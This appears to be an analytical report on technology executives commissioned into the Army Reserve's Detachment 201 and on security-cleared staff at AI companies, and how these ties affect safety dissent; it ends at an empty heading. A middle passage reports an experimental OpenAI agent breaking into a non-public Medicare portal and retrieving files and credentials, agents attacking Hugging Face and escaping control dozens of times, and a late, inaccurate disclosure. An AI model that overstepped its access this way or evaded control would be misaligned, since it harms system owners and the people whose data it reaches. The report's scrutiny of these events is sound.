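# Technology Executives as Army Reserve Officers and Security-Cleared Staff at AI Companies: Effects on Safety Dissent and Disclosure

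## Reserve commissions, security clearances and why staff warnings matter

Since 2025, reserve commissions and security clearances have formally tied people at American AI companies to the US military and intelligence agencies. A commission makes someone a part-time military officer, and a clearance lets someone handle government secrets on the condition that they don't disclose them. The Army swore in four technology executives as reserve officers in June 2025 and commissioned a second group a year later, while AI companies took on classified government work that only cleared employees can do.

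Reserve commissions and security clearances are both relevant to safety dissent, which is an employee's objection, raised inside or outside the company, that a model or a decision about it is dangerous. Dissent can range from a sceptical comment on a launch document to a resignation followed by testimony to a legislature. Only developers can fully inspect their systems, so what the public can know about them depends partly on whether employees object and whether anyone outside the company hears about it.

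### What a reserve commission involves

The Army Reserve is the US Army's federally controlled part-time force. Its officers hold the same ranks as full-time officers and have the same authority to give orders when on duty. They traditionally serve one weekend a month and two weeks a year and otherwise live as civilians, though the government can call them up full-time in a war or national emergency.

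A reservist's duty status is whether he or she is serving at a given moment. During a training weekend, a reserve officer is subject to military law and must obey lawful orders. When the same person returns to a company job on Monday, he or she is for most purposes a civilian outside military law. Federal ethics rules also depend on duty status, but in a more complicated way. The officer keeps the commission whether on or off duty.

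On appointment, an officer takes the same oath that federal law prescribes for civilian officials: to support and defend the Constitution, to bear it true faith and allegiance, and to discharge the duties of the office faithfully. Enlisted soldiers also swear to obey the President and the officers above them. The officer's oath does not include that promise, although military law requires officers to obey. It also includes no promise of secrecy and no guidance for an executive whose employer wants one thing while the Army wants another. Such an executive has a "dual loyalty", meaning duties to two bodies whose interests can diverge. The term does not imply bad faith.

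Most officers earn their commissions through a military academy, a university training programme or officer candidate school. A direct commission instead appoints civilians for their professional experience. Doctors, lawyers and chaplains are the usual recipients, and Task & Purpose's *The Army hopes to lure civilian tech workers by letting some join* puts the typical number at fewer than 50 a year. Applicants go through medical and security screening. Those in the Army's expanded programme for technical specialists then take a short course in basic soldiering, such as land navigation and marksmanship, followed by the full training for their branch. Army officials told the outlet that the process used to take about 18 months, which drove away many candidates, and that they had cut it to about six.

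Most of those recruits will enter as lieutenants and captains and work in ordinary units. The executives instead join Detachment 201, also called the Executive Innovation Corps. The U.S. Army's founding announcement, *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025), describes it as a unit of senior technology executives who serve part-time as senior advisers on targeted projects. A year later, the Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* also described applicants as coming from executive level and advising senior Army leaders. The first four, from companies including Palantir and Meta, entered as lieutenant colonels, and Task & Purpose reported that they kept their company jobs.

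Under section 12203 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the President alone appoints reserve officers up to and including lieutenant colonel. Appointments from colonel upward need the Senate's consent, apart from a few exceptions that the section lists. In the full-time Regular Army, section 531, which PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §531* reproduces, lets the President appoint officers alone only as far as captain. An executive can therefore join the Reserve as a lieutenant colonel without the Senate vote that joining the Regular Army at that rank would require.

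The Army may have picked the rank to avoid Senate review, but the law alone doesn't prove that it did. The review would probably have been limited, since the Senate approves most military appointments in long lists without a hearing. Still, a nomination would have given senators a chance to ask about the executives' company shareholdings, and any senator could have objected.

Section 12203 also makes reserve appointments indefinite, held "during the pleasure of the President". The government can therefore threaten to revoke the commission of an executive who criticises how it uses AI. For most people in Detachment 201, the commission presumably adds little to their income but more to their standing in Washington.

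### What a security clearance involves

The government classifies information at three levels, based on the harm its disclosure could cause: Confidential (damage to national security), Secret (serious damage) and Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage). Some Top Secret material, especially about intelligence sources and methods, is further divided into compartments, each requiring separate approval for access.

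A government agency or a company with classified work must sponsor anyone seeking a security clearance. The employee then fills in a long questionnaire about foreign contacts, debts, drug use and past conduct, federal investigators check the answers, and government adjudicators decide whether to grant the clearance. For most company staff, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, handles both the investigation and the decision. The employer starts the process but cannot determine its outcome. It keeps some leverage afterwards because it can move an employee off the classified work and must report certain adverse information to the government.

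"Cleared staff" are employees whom the government has found eligible in this way. To see classified information, they must also need it for their assigned work, and whoever controls the information must decide whether they do before sharing it. Suppose a company adapts a model for a classified network and finds during testing that the model ignores instructions to stop. If the results are classified, neither an uncleared safety researcher nor a colleague who has a Top Secret clearance but works on a different project would be allowed to see them. Engineers ordinarily check a concern by asking whoever knows most about it, but in this situation doing so can be unlawful.

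Before first gaining access to classified information, an employee signs a nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312. The agreement is with the United States, so it still applies after the employee leaves the company. It lasts for life and carries penalties for breach, but it covers only classified information, an important limit for an employee considering dissent. Officials can classify information only if it belongs to the government, comes from work done for it or is under its control. A company's own commercial test results do not become secret just because the person who ran the test holds a clearance.

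A company needs its own government approval, called a facility clearance, to handle classified information. An agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company. The government reviews the company's foreign ownership and influence, and requires its most senior manager and certain security officials to hold clearances. The company must also run a programme to detect insider threats, meaning staff who might leak or misuse secrets. Classified work therefore changes a company's management and internal security as well as the duties of the engineers who do it.

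### Two ties, two places in the company

Executives who accept reserve commissions take on a military role alongside their company jobs, which would affect dissent differently from the secrecy duties that come with an employee's security clearance. A person can have one without the other, though some of the officers are likely to have both because the Army does security screening of applicants.

A researcher who signs the government's security clearance agreement accepts restrictions that apply to her personally. Her chief technology officer's commission as a lieutenant colonel places no restrictions on her, and she may never deal with the Army. If the commission influences her at all, it does so through her expectations of him, such as whether he will welcome an objection to a military project or has already taken a side. We can learn a lot from the law about how the agreement affects her,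 but the commission's influence is a matter of workplace behaviour and much harder to observe.

### What insiders see first

Employees of an AI company see test results before anyone outside does. They can search the logs of what a model did in training, and they know which findings the company left out of a published safety report. An outside expert may be just as able to judge a danger but not know that it exists.

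In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. According to the company statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one task was to research government spending per person on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures, then discovered a way into the non-public side of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

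Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates, using emails and messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian eastern time (18 June in the United States). By 12 August OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally, during a review of past runs that began after the company's agents attacked the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. On 10 September OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public. The company had therefore known about the incident for at least 29 days before it told the agency whose server its agent had entered. The public learned of it on 24 September, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported at the time.

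OpenAI is not to blame for all of that delay. Services Australia did not notice the email for almost 36 hours, and the Prime Minister's office heard nine days after it arrived. But OpenAI was responsible for the 29 days before the email went out, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking first is reasonable in principle, since a false alarm wastes a victim's time, but after four weeks of checking the email was still inaccurate. It reported no evidence of access to credentials, while OpenAI's later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

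Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, conceded much of this at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying it is "better to inform, even with partial information". According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, he also told the committee that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and gone to their technical counterparts, and that with new real-time monitoring the company had alerted the state of New South Wales to a later hack within 48 hours.

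No specific rule required OpenAI to report the incident. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech report on Australia's plans for mandatory incident reporting, notes that disclosure of such incidents was still entirely at the companies' discretion. Without a reporting rule, an employee who urges immediate disclosure is one of the few things that can shorten the delay. It is not publicly known whether anyone at OpenAI did so between 12 August and 10 September, and no public evidence connects the delay to a clearance or a commissioned officer. The case shows only that insiders can know about an incident for weeks while the people affected do not.

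Insiders do not always know first, either. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach in its own logs. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI claimed that it learned of its loss of control from the victim, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against the company in November 2026. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped. Staff can give a warning only if they are looking for problems and can reach someone with the power to act.

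California also alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The article also reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, a higher number than it had made public. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet decided the case.

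### Two rival hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that ties to the state discourage or block safety warnings. A clearance could make it illegal for an employee to repeat part of what she knows. It could also make her cautious about the rest, since losing a clearance can mean losing the job. A commission would affect the officer's subordinates at the company, who may keep quiet without being asked because they expect an executive who advises the Army to dismiss complaints about Army projects.

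The second hypothesis is that reserve commissions and security clearances put safety-minded people where they can see problems and object to them. Someone will build AI for classified use, and critics without clearances will know almost nothing about it. A cleared engineer can read the test results and refuse to approve a system. An executive who is a reserve officer can tell a general that a model is unreliable, and the general may be more likely to believe the executive than a campaign group.

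Both of these could be partly true. Clearances might silence people while commissions make no difference, or the same clearance might let an engineer raise concerns inside a secret programme but not outside it. Neither tie might matter much compared with the ordinary pressures of working at a company, such as loyalty to colleagues, unvested shares and the fear of being wrong. The Medicare delay can be explained without military ties.

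The hypotheses are hard to test because each predicts events that outsiders rarely see. An employee's decision not to write a memo usually leaves no record, and almost nobody is allowed to read the record of a classified meeting in which an officer talks the Army out of a bad deployment. Both hypotheses predict public silence from cleared staff, so that silence alone is not evidence for either. More useful evidence would be a documented attempt to warn that shows how the commission or clearance affected what happened next, or a comparison of how readily cleared and uncleared people doing similar work raise concerns.

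## What the public record shows about Detachment 201

Most of what the public knows about Detachment 201 comes from two Army press releases and Army spokesmen's answers to reporters. These statements are reliable enough on names, dates and formal rules, but their account of what the officers achieved is the Army's description of its own programme. They contain almost nothing about the officers' day jobs, where any effect on safety dissent would arise.

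### The seven officers

Gen. Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, swore in the first four officers on 13 June 2025. Shyam Sankar was chief technology officer of Palantir, a data-analysis company with large military contracts, and Andrew Bosworth held the same post at Meta. Kevin Weil was OpenAI's chief product officer. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, was advising Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up.

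The plan predates the second Trump administration. According to Defense One (2025), the defense secretary's office had floated it to the armed services about 18 months earlier, and the Army volunteered to run a pilot. Sankar dates his own pitch to about the same time. He told USA TODAY that he spoke to several services and personally recruited the other three members (Mayes-Osterman, 2025, *Tech execs join the Army. Critics say it's an ethical minefield*). The Army held no open call for that first group, according to a Wired account that Defense One quoted. McGrew had also once worked at Palantir, so half the group had a Palantir background.

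Recruitment then became more open. Later in June 2025 the Army put up a website for applicants, which Task & Purpose's *The Army launched a website so tech bros can sign up* (2025) described. By the following summer it wanted candidates with at least ten years' experience and a record of growing organisations, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026). Army Secretary Dan Driscoll swore in the second group on 10 June 2026. The U.S. Army gave these positions for all seven that day:

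| Officer | Sworn in | Position given in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shyam Sankar | June 2025 | Chief technology officer, Palantir |
| Andrew Bosworth | June 2025 | Chief technology officer, Meta |
| Kevin Weil | June 2025 | Former chief product officer, OpenAI (no current employer given) |
| Bob McGrew | June 2025 | Adviser, Thinking Machines Lab; former research lead, OpenAI |
| Dane Knecht | June 2026 | Chief technology officer, Cloudflare |
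| Sam Pullara | June 2026 | Managing director and chief technology officer, Sutter Hill Ventures |
| Serkan Piantino | June 2026 | Co-founder, Facebook AI Research; former vice president of products, Reddit (no current employer given) |

The Army calls Weil OpenAI's former chief product officer, but Sampson, reporting on the same ceremony for Military Times, still gave that as his current title, probably repeating the 2025 list. The Army is more likely to be right, but "former" doesn't establish that Weil had left OpenAI, because he could have moved to a different job there.

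The Army did not describe any of the seven as having an AI safety role, so their job titles are the best available guide to their involvement in safety decisions. A chief product officer at OpenAI would normally have a say in what the company releases and when, so Weil was probably closer to safety decisions than anyone else in the unit when he joined. McGrew had overseen research at OpenAI but had left that post the previous November, so he no longer had authority over the company's safety staff. Bosworth is a senior executive at a company that trains its own large models, but the Army's account does not indicate how involved he is in approving their release.

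The other companies are further from model development. Palantir mostly builds software around models that other companies train, Cloudflare sells a platform that sits between websites and their visitors, and Sutter Hill is a venture capital firm. None of the 2026 recruits was listed as working at a leading model developer. The worry that researchers might hesitate to contradict a boss who is also an Army officer therefore applies most clearly to Meta and, at least until Weil changed jobs, to OpenAI. Neither Google nor Anthropic has an executive in the unit.

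### Training, hours and pay

Reports differ on how long the first group trained. Col. Dave Butler, a spokesman for the chief of staff, told Task & Purpose that the four would get up to two weeks of online and in-person instruction at Fort Benning in Georgia, instead of the usual six-week course for directly commissioned officers. El País' *Destacamento 201, la unidad del Ejército de EE UU dirigida por ejecutivos* (2026) put the training at four weeks. Butler is a named official, but he was describing a plan, and the course may have run longer.

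El País also noted that McGrew and Weil forgot to salute George after taking the oath, and took this as a sign that their training had been light. The missed salutes are not evidence of that, because the four were not due at Fort Benning until late July, weeks after the ceremony. The second group is taking the standard course partly online and partly in person, and must pass fitness tests and qualify with weapons.

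The minimum commitment is 112 hours a year, or 14 eight-hour days. Lt. Col. Orlandon Howard, an Army spokesman, confirmed the hourly figure to Task & Purpose in June 2026. *Big Tech executives are joining a special Army unit* (Baker, 2026) also gives it and adds that members can work remotely. In June 2025 the Army had said that the executives would keep the usual reserve schedule, about 38 days a year. The two statements are compatible if the officers serve much more than the minimum, but the Army has released no totals. The second group signed eight-year contracts as Individual Mobilization Augmentees, reservists whom the military assigns individually to an existing headquarters or staff. Such officers often keep a different schedule from units that train together.

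The Army has also contradicted itself on whether the executives could go to war. Computer Weekly reported that the Army confirmed in 2025 that it would not send them to any theatre of war. In early 2026, Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, called them "deployable assets".

A part-time lieutenant colonel with no earlier service makes roughly $10,000 a year, depending on hours. Sankar pledged to give his pay to Army Emergency Relief, a charity for soldiers and their families. Pay and hours this small are unlikely to change how an executive runs a company, though regular access to generals might.

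### What the officers worked on

Sankar said he would concentrate on recruitment and talent. In July 2025 Maj. Matthew Visser, a spokesman, told Mayes-Osterman that the other three officers would work on subjects including autonomy, human performance and the "organic industrial base", the Army's term for the arsenals, depots and ammunition plants it owns. Visser did not say which officer would work on which subject.

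A year later the Army credited the four with influencing its analysis of munitions supply data, investment in the industrial base, and strategies for autonomous systems and defence against drones. DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) draws on a January interview with Miller. He said the officers had helped the Army place software developers in operational units such as the 4th Infantry Division, which the Army uses to try out new technology. He said they had also identified supply chains for critical munitions, aiming to shorten manufacturing times, and helped adapt methods from self-driving cars to flying and seagoing robots.

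These are plausible uses of a technology executive's knowledge, and adapting commercial autonomy for military robots plainly involves AI. But "influenced" could describe anything from writing a strategy to commenting on a draft. DefenseScoop asked for specifics and received the same list. Howard told Baker that the officers hold brainstorming sessions with senior leaders and advise Army teams directly on technical changes to systems. The technical advice is more hands-on than the "strategic counsel" in the press release, but Baker still found the officers' daily duties unclear.

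Nobody has publicly described any of the seven testing a model for dangerous behaviour or advising the Army against using one. That may only reflect what the Army's press office thinks is worth announcing. If an officer improved safety by persuading a general to drop an unreliable system, the Army would have little reason to publicise it.

### How the safeguards were described

In June 2025 Steve Warren, then an Army spokesman, said that the executives would make no acquisition decisions and would be subject to the same conflict-of-interest rules as other reservists. Coverage that month reported that they would not recuse themselves from business with the Pentagon. The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* later made a narrower claim, that the officers would not have to recuse themselves from all such business.

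In July 2025 Mayes-Osterman reported that the executives had filled in forms declaring potential conflicts of interest, and that military lawyers review these forms and can order an officer to sell investments related to his service. Sankar told her that lawyers decided which subjects he could work on and that recruitment was "a safe space". In January 2026 Miller described "very tight guardrails" and said that Sankar could not deal with any AI programme as a reserve officer.

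The fullest account of the conflict-of-interest rules dates from the second ceremony, when Howard told DefenseScoop that members must recuse themselves from any matter affecting their financial interests. He said the safeguards also include a confidential financial disclosure on the government's standard OGE Form 450, annual ethics training and a legal review of each work task, and that the law bars the officers from choosing vendors. The Army had not yet given the three new officers any projects because it was still reviewing their disclosures.

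The Army probably changed how it described the rules more than it changed the rules themselves. Howard cited the Joint Ethics Regulation, the Pentagon's general ethics rulebook, which is much older than Detachment 201. The federal conflict-of-interest statutes behind recusal are older still. Within six weeks of the first ceremony, officials had also described conflict forms and legal review. Practice may have become stricter, since lawyers now review every task and new members wait for clearance before they start, but the Army has not said whether the first four members also had to wait. It has published no written policy for the unit that would show when each safeguard began.

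The early reports of no recusal and the later talk of mandatory recusal can also both be right, because Howard's list covers what members do as officers, and he described no limit on what they do as executives. Sankar must stay out of matters that affect his Palantir shares while he is serving as an officer, but he can still help sell software to the Pentagon in his job at the company.

Outsiders can't check how well the recusals work. The disclosure form is confidential, and the Army has not released its lawyers' reviews or given an example of a task they refused. Miller described the bar on AI programmes only for Sankar, so it is unclear whether Bosworth and Weil were under a similar one. Suppose Bosworth was the officer who worked on autonomy. Meta had just agreed to pursue military work with Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous weapons, so a reviewer would have had to decide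 whether a general strategy for autonomous systems affected Meta's interests. There are reasonable arguments either way. Without knowing which officer had which subject, nobody outside the Army can tell whether the question came up.

A ban on choosing vendors also doesn't stop officers from influencing what kind of product the Army decides it needs, long before it compares bids. According to The Week's *Army commissions tech execs as officer recruits*, the first group's role included advising on how to acquire more commercial technology. An officer could give that advice honestly, never see a bid, and still enlarge the market his employer sells in.

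Strict recusal has a drawback for safety as well, because stricter rules protect the Army's purchasing from Sankar's interests but also limit its use of what he knows about AI. If he can't deal with any AI programme as an officer, he can't use that role to warn a general that an AI system is unreliable, even if a competitor made it. He could still give the warning as Palantir's technology chief, but the general would then have reason to treat it as a sales pitch.

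### Contracts and the complaint to the Inspector General

The companies were doing substantial military business when their executives joined. Mayes-Osterman put the companies' combined military contracts at more than a billion dollars. Palantir had won a $795 million Army contract in May 2025, and Meta announced that month that it would help build headsets for soldiers. OpenAI's $200 million defence contract became public within days of the swearing-in. Thinking Machines Lab, however, had no Army contracts. By April 2026, Fortune (2026) put Palantir's Army contract at $10 billion. The Next Web put Sankar's reported holdings of Palantir stock and options at more than $200 million.

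The timing looks bad but doesn't show that the commissions won any business. Palantir's May award came before the ceremony, and OpenAI's followed so closely that the work behind it must have started earlier. Palantir's later growth is harder to judge, because the company was already among the Pentagon's main software suppliers and no public document links Sankar's reserve work to a contract. The figures do show that he has a very large financial interest in how the Army uses AI.

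On 1 July 2025 the Democracy Defenders Fund, a watchdog group, wrote to the Pentagon's Inspector General to ask for an investigation. According to MeriTalk, the group pointed to the executives' continuing company jobs, their lack of military experience and the money at stake. It warned of "a real risk" that they would engage in self-dealing or use non-public government information to help their employers. It also cited the federal rule against officials taking part in official matters that could bring gain or loss to themselves or their employers. The group did not claim that any of the four executives had already broken the law.

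The group wrote that the Army had put AI company officials in roles "overseeing the use and deployment of artificial intelligence". The word "overseeing" is questionable, because Army officials have consistently described the officers as advisers without decision-making power. The group's point about non-public information is stronger. An officer who recuses himself from a decision still knows what he heard in a planning session about the weapons the Army expects to need in five years.

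The letter was addressed to Steven Stebbins. For most of 2025, he was acting head of the Inspector General's office at what the administration now calls the Department of War, according to his official biography (DoW OIG, 2026). Platte Moring took over as the Senate-confirmed Inspector General on 22 December, DoW OIG announced. No report, announced investigation or published refusal is known. When The Next Web mentioned the complaint in June 2026, it reported only that the group had made the request. Inspectors general often neither confirm nor deny open inquiries, so the silence doesn't show whether the office has cleared the officers or is investigating them.

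Other critics focused on purchasing and rank. Dru Brenner-Beck, a retired lieutenant colonel and former deputy general counsel for the Army's inspector general, told Mayes-Osterman that the executives had "blatant conflicts of interest" and that their companies' competitors would have reason to ask questions. Shannon Szukala, a security analyst and Iraq veteran quoted in El País, objected that the Army had given the executives rank when it could have made them technical advisers. She thought this cheapened a career officer's long commitment. Shannon French, a professor who taught military ethics at the Naval Academy, made an argument more relevant to safety, that the companies' own hype about AI was driving the change more than military need was. If she is right, the Army particularly needs people who will tell it what the technology can't do, and executives with shares in AI companies are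 poorly placed to do that.

### The case for putting executives in uniform

Supporters of Detachment 201 argue that the Pentagon is slow to adopt new technology and has too few people who understand it, and most critics agree. Katherine Kuzminski of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that a war in the Indo-Pacific would require the military to call on more people like the detachment's officers. She would also include logistics experts from companies such as UPS and FedEx. Her argument supports preparing such people before a war, but it doesn't settle whether they should still be executives at companies that supply the military.

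The Pentagon already hires outside specialists as civilians, called "highly qualified experts", which raises the question of why the executives needed commissions. Miller told DefenseScoop that they wanted to serve in uniform and that their education and experience justified a higher rank than lieutenant. He added that units respond differently to someone who wears the uniform and shares their conditions. Ángel Gómez de Ágreda, a Spanish reserve colonel and analyst, told El País that the executives would have struggled to talk naturally to commanders if they had held junior ranks. He also thought the Army wanted to make its cooperation with these particular companies visible.

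Miller's argument seems right for an officer who spends weeks with a division in the field, but it is weaker for one who serves 14 days a year, partly by video call. Warren gave a franker reason in 2025, telling USA TODAY that the Army was "getting them on the inside" and wanted them "invested". Being invested might improve their advice, since people who feel responsible for an institution often work harder for it. It might equally make them slower to criticise the Army or the products it has chosen.

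Sankar, who announced his commission in an essay, told Mayes-Osterman that the motive was patriotism and that his critics showed how cynical the country had become. He has argued that China poses a threat comparable to those of the Second World War and the Cold War. Butler said there was "plenty of precedent" for such appointments, and the Army did commission industrialists during the Second World War.

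There is no good reason to doubt that Sankar believes this, and he doesn't need the reserve pay. But the concern about conflicts remains even if he is sincere. Someone who thinks the country urgently needs military AI, and whose company sells it, may find it hard to give full weight to an engineer's warning that a product is not ready. Conviction alone could have that effect, even if he gave no thought to profit.

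Palantir's employees could also have learned their technology chief's views without the commission. In March 2026, Semafor's *Palantir CTO says US has ‘lost deterrence’* (2026) reported his argument that AI companies should work with the Pentagon in the national interest. A month later, Palantir published a manifesto that supported military conscription. If an engineer there kept quiet about a defence project, it would be hard to tell whether the reason was the commission, the speeches or the company's main line of business. Employees at Meta, where most of the business is consumer products, might have learned more from a technology chief's decision to join the Army.

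### A board that advised in public

The Pentagon had earlier taken advice from technology executives through the Defense Innovation Board, which it created in 2016. The board's first chairman was Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its members came from companies, universities and research institutes, and they advised the defense secretary and other senior leaders on subjects including AI, software and data.

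The board operated under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that generally requires the government to announce an advisory committee's meetings, open them to the public and make its papers available. Officials can close a session for reasons such as classified content, but the board's meetings were usually open. In 2019 the board voted in public on ethical principles for military AI, and the Pentagon adopted them the following year. A researcher who thought the principles were too weak could read the text, see who had proposed it and object before the Pentagon acted.

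Detachment 201 gives outsiders no such opportunity. The open-meeting law exempts groups made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal officers and employees, and the Army presumably regards its reservists as such. The law also doesn't cover one officer's advice to a general. There is no evidence that the Army chose commissions to avoid the law, but there are no public minutes of the seven officers' advice on autonomous systems, and the public learns of it through a sentence in a press release a year later.

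The board had conflicts of interest, since the head of Google's parent company chaired it, and its members could talk privately to officials between meetings. Military status has one advantage over board membership, which is that officers on duty answer to commanders and military law in a way that civilian advisers do not. However, that accountability is to the Army and does not help an outside researcher or a worried employee. In 2026 the Pentagon merged the board with the Defense Science Board into the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board.

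### The Navy's version

The Navy announced a similar programme, the Navy Innovation Unit, in June 2026. Ben Kohlmann, the assistant secretary responsible for Navy personnel and reserves, described it in November. *Navy’s new innovation unit seen as key pipeline for bringing private sector* (Harper, 2026) reports that the unit starts with 15 existing reservists who work at leading Silicon Valley organisations. The Navy is pairing them with ten founders and chief executives whom it will commission directly as lieutenant commanders or commanders. A Navy commander is equal in rank to an Army lieutenant colonel. About 300 people applied for the ten places after the Navy advertised them on social media.

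The Navy asked applicants for more evidence of hands-on technical work than the Army did. Task & Purpose reported that the Navy would assess them on significant open-source projects, patent applications and academic publications. Kohlmann said that the recruits would get "a chance to go run wild within our systems". People who work inside naval systems could find faults that an occasional adviser would miss. They would also see more that could help their companies, and Harper's report includes nothing about recusal or disclosure. Existing reserve ethics rules presumably apply, as they do in the Army.

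The 15 existing reservists show that technology companies already employed part-time military officers, a fact that the attention on Detachment 201 tends to obscure. The companies employed them without a ceremony or a press release, and their colleagues may never have thought about it. If commissions do discourage objections at work, an executive's commission is likely to matter more than an engineer's, because the executive can affect other people's projects and careers.

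### Meetings and safety decisions

The Army has released no minutes, calendars or attendance lists for the officers' sessions with senior leaders. If lawyers do review each task, the Army must have a fairly complete list of what every officer has worked on, and Congress or a journalist could ask for it. But the list would show only topics, not whether Bosworth told a general that a language model was too unreliable for some purpose, or whether an executive went back to his company with a new idea of what the Army would tolerate.

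Even less is public about what happened inside the companies. Reporting on the unit does not cover who attended the launch reviews for a particular model, what objections staff raised or how the officer responded. It includes no account from an employee of withholding a concern because of a boss's commission, or of a boss using military contacts to get a concern heard. Journalists and watchdogs have mostly asked about contracts, and no coverage of the two ceremonies quotes a safety researcher at Meta, OpenAI or Palantir.

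A before-and-after comparison would also be hard to interpret. If Meta's staff raised fewer objections to military projects after June 2025, Bosworth's commission might not be the reason. Meta had already started opening its Llama models to military use and had announced the headset work before its technology chief took the oath, so employees already had reasons to expect less sympathy for such objections.

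## What company and government documents show about cleared staff

No AI company is known to have published how many of its employees hold security clearances. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency presumably has the numbers, since it handles most of the applications, but no breakdown by company is public. The best substitutes are job postings, official announcements and OpenAI's summary of one contract. They show that OpenAI and Anthropic have each built a permanent office for classified work since late 2024, but those offices could serve thirty people or several hundred.

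### Job postings in place of a headcount

Anthropic needed clearances at least partly for safety testing. In December 2024 it was advertising for a facility security officer, the employee who runs a contractor's security programme under government rules. The advertisement, *Facility Security Officer (FSO)*, linked the job to Anthropic's work with government agencies on testing models for national security risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Some of that testing is hard to do without clearances, because the facts that would make a model's answer about nuclear weapons dangerous are secret.

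In early 2025, Anthropic advertised for a *Head of Public Sector Security* to guide it through the facility clearance process. By 2026 it held facility clearances. Its job posting for a *Personnel Security Management Specialist* described contracts involving both ordinary classified information and Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), intelligence material that requires separate approval. The move from seeking a facility clearance to holding more than one is the strongest evidence of growth at either company.

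The new specialist would be the second person hired to Anthropic's industrial security team since the programme began, so the programme was probably still small. But two people can process clearances for a much larger group, and Anthropic wanted the specialist to use its Claude models to automate the paperwork where possible.

In 2025, OpenAI advertised for a *Head of Industrial Security* with at least ten years' experience, including building several secure facilities from the ground up and getting the government to accredit them. OpenAI's *Industrial Security* is an ad for staff to support classified facilities and "sensitive R&D initiatives", and its *Senior Special Programs Security Manager* is an ad for a manager to run security for Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) and Special Access Programs. Special Access Programs have tighter controls than their classification level alone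 would require, and only people on an approved list can learn about them.

In its *Personnel Security Specialist* job listing, OpenAI asked for someone who could manage a "high-volume case queue", which is the nearest thing to a count of cleared staff in these documents. But the job covers visit requests, security briefings and departures as well as new clearances, so one cleared employee could account for several cases a year.

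Both companies also recruit for technical jobs that involve clearances. OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer, Gov* builds systems alongside defence and intelligence customers and travels up to half the time. Anthropic required an active Top Secret clearance with SCI access for its *Solutions Architect, National Security*. For another government-facing job, it required proof of US citizenship and treated a clearance as an advantage.

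A job posting is good evidence that a company wants certain work done, but it doesn't reliably show how many people do it, because a vacancy may go unfilled or one advertisement may lead to ten hires. OpenAI listed the clearance as something that would help its government engineers "thrive", so some may start without one. Postings also miss employees who obtain clearances after they join. This gap matters because OpenAI has promised that cleared safety and alignment researchers will be involved in its military work, but none of these advertisements is for such a researcher.

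### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

OpenAI made that promise when it agreed to deploy its models on classified systems. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman told staff at an all-hands meeting on the afternoon of 27 February 2026 that a deal might be emerging. The company struck the deal hours later, just after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over limits on military use. It was OpenAI's first contract for classified operations, according to *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026).

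The next day OpenAI published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which summarizes the contract and quotes some of it. The department may use the models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI named three uses it would not accept: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. It said that, to protect these limits, the models would run only in the cloud, OpenAI would control the "safety stack" of filters and monitoring around them, the contract would restrict their use, and cleared OpenAI staff would be involved.

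OpenAI's description of its agreement with the Pentagon promises in one sentence that OpenAI engineers with clearances will help the government, with "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". The contract clauses that OpenAI quoted do not include this promise. The full contract is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon must give the researchers access or whether OpenAI was describing its own plans.

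#### What the researchers could check

OpenAI said its setup would let it independently verify that nobody crossed the red lines, partly through classifiers, which are smaller models that read the main model's inputs and outputs and can block an exchange or flag it for review. Someone has to look at the flagged exchanges to decide whether the classifier was right. On a classified network that person needs a clearance, which is the most practical reason to have cleared safety researchers.

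They could also test whether a model on the classified network refuses the same requests as the public version, or whether an update has made it less reliable. OpenAI hasn't described their duties in this detail, but these are ordinary tasks for safety researchers and would be hard to do from outside the network.

Even with full access to the exchanges, the researchers could not check some things. If an analyst asked the model to match two lists of phone locations, the request could look the same whether the phones belonged to foreign soldiers or to Americans, and it might not show the analyst's legal authority. To judge whether the use crosses a red line, the researchers would have to know about the operation, and the government decides who knows about it. Altman told employees that OpenAI does not "get to make operational decisions" about the Pentagon's use of its technology, according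 to International Business Times UK's *Sam Altman Confirms OpenAI Technology Deployment Inside Pentagon Systems*.

#### What the published text leaves out

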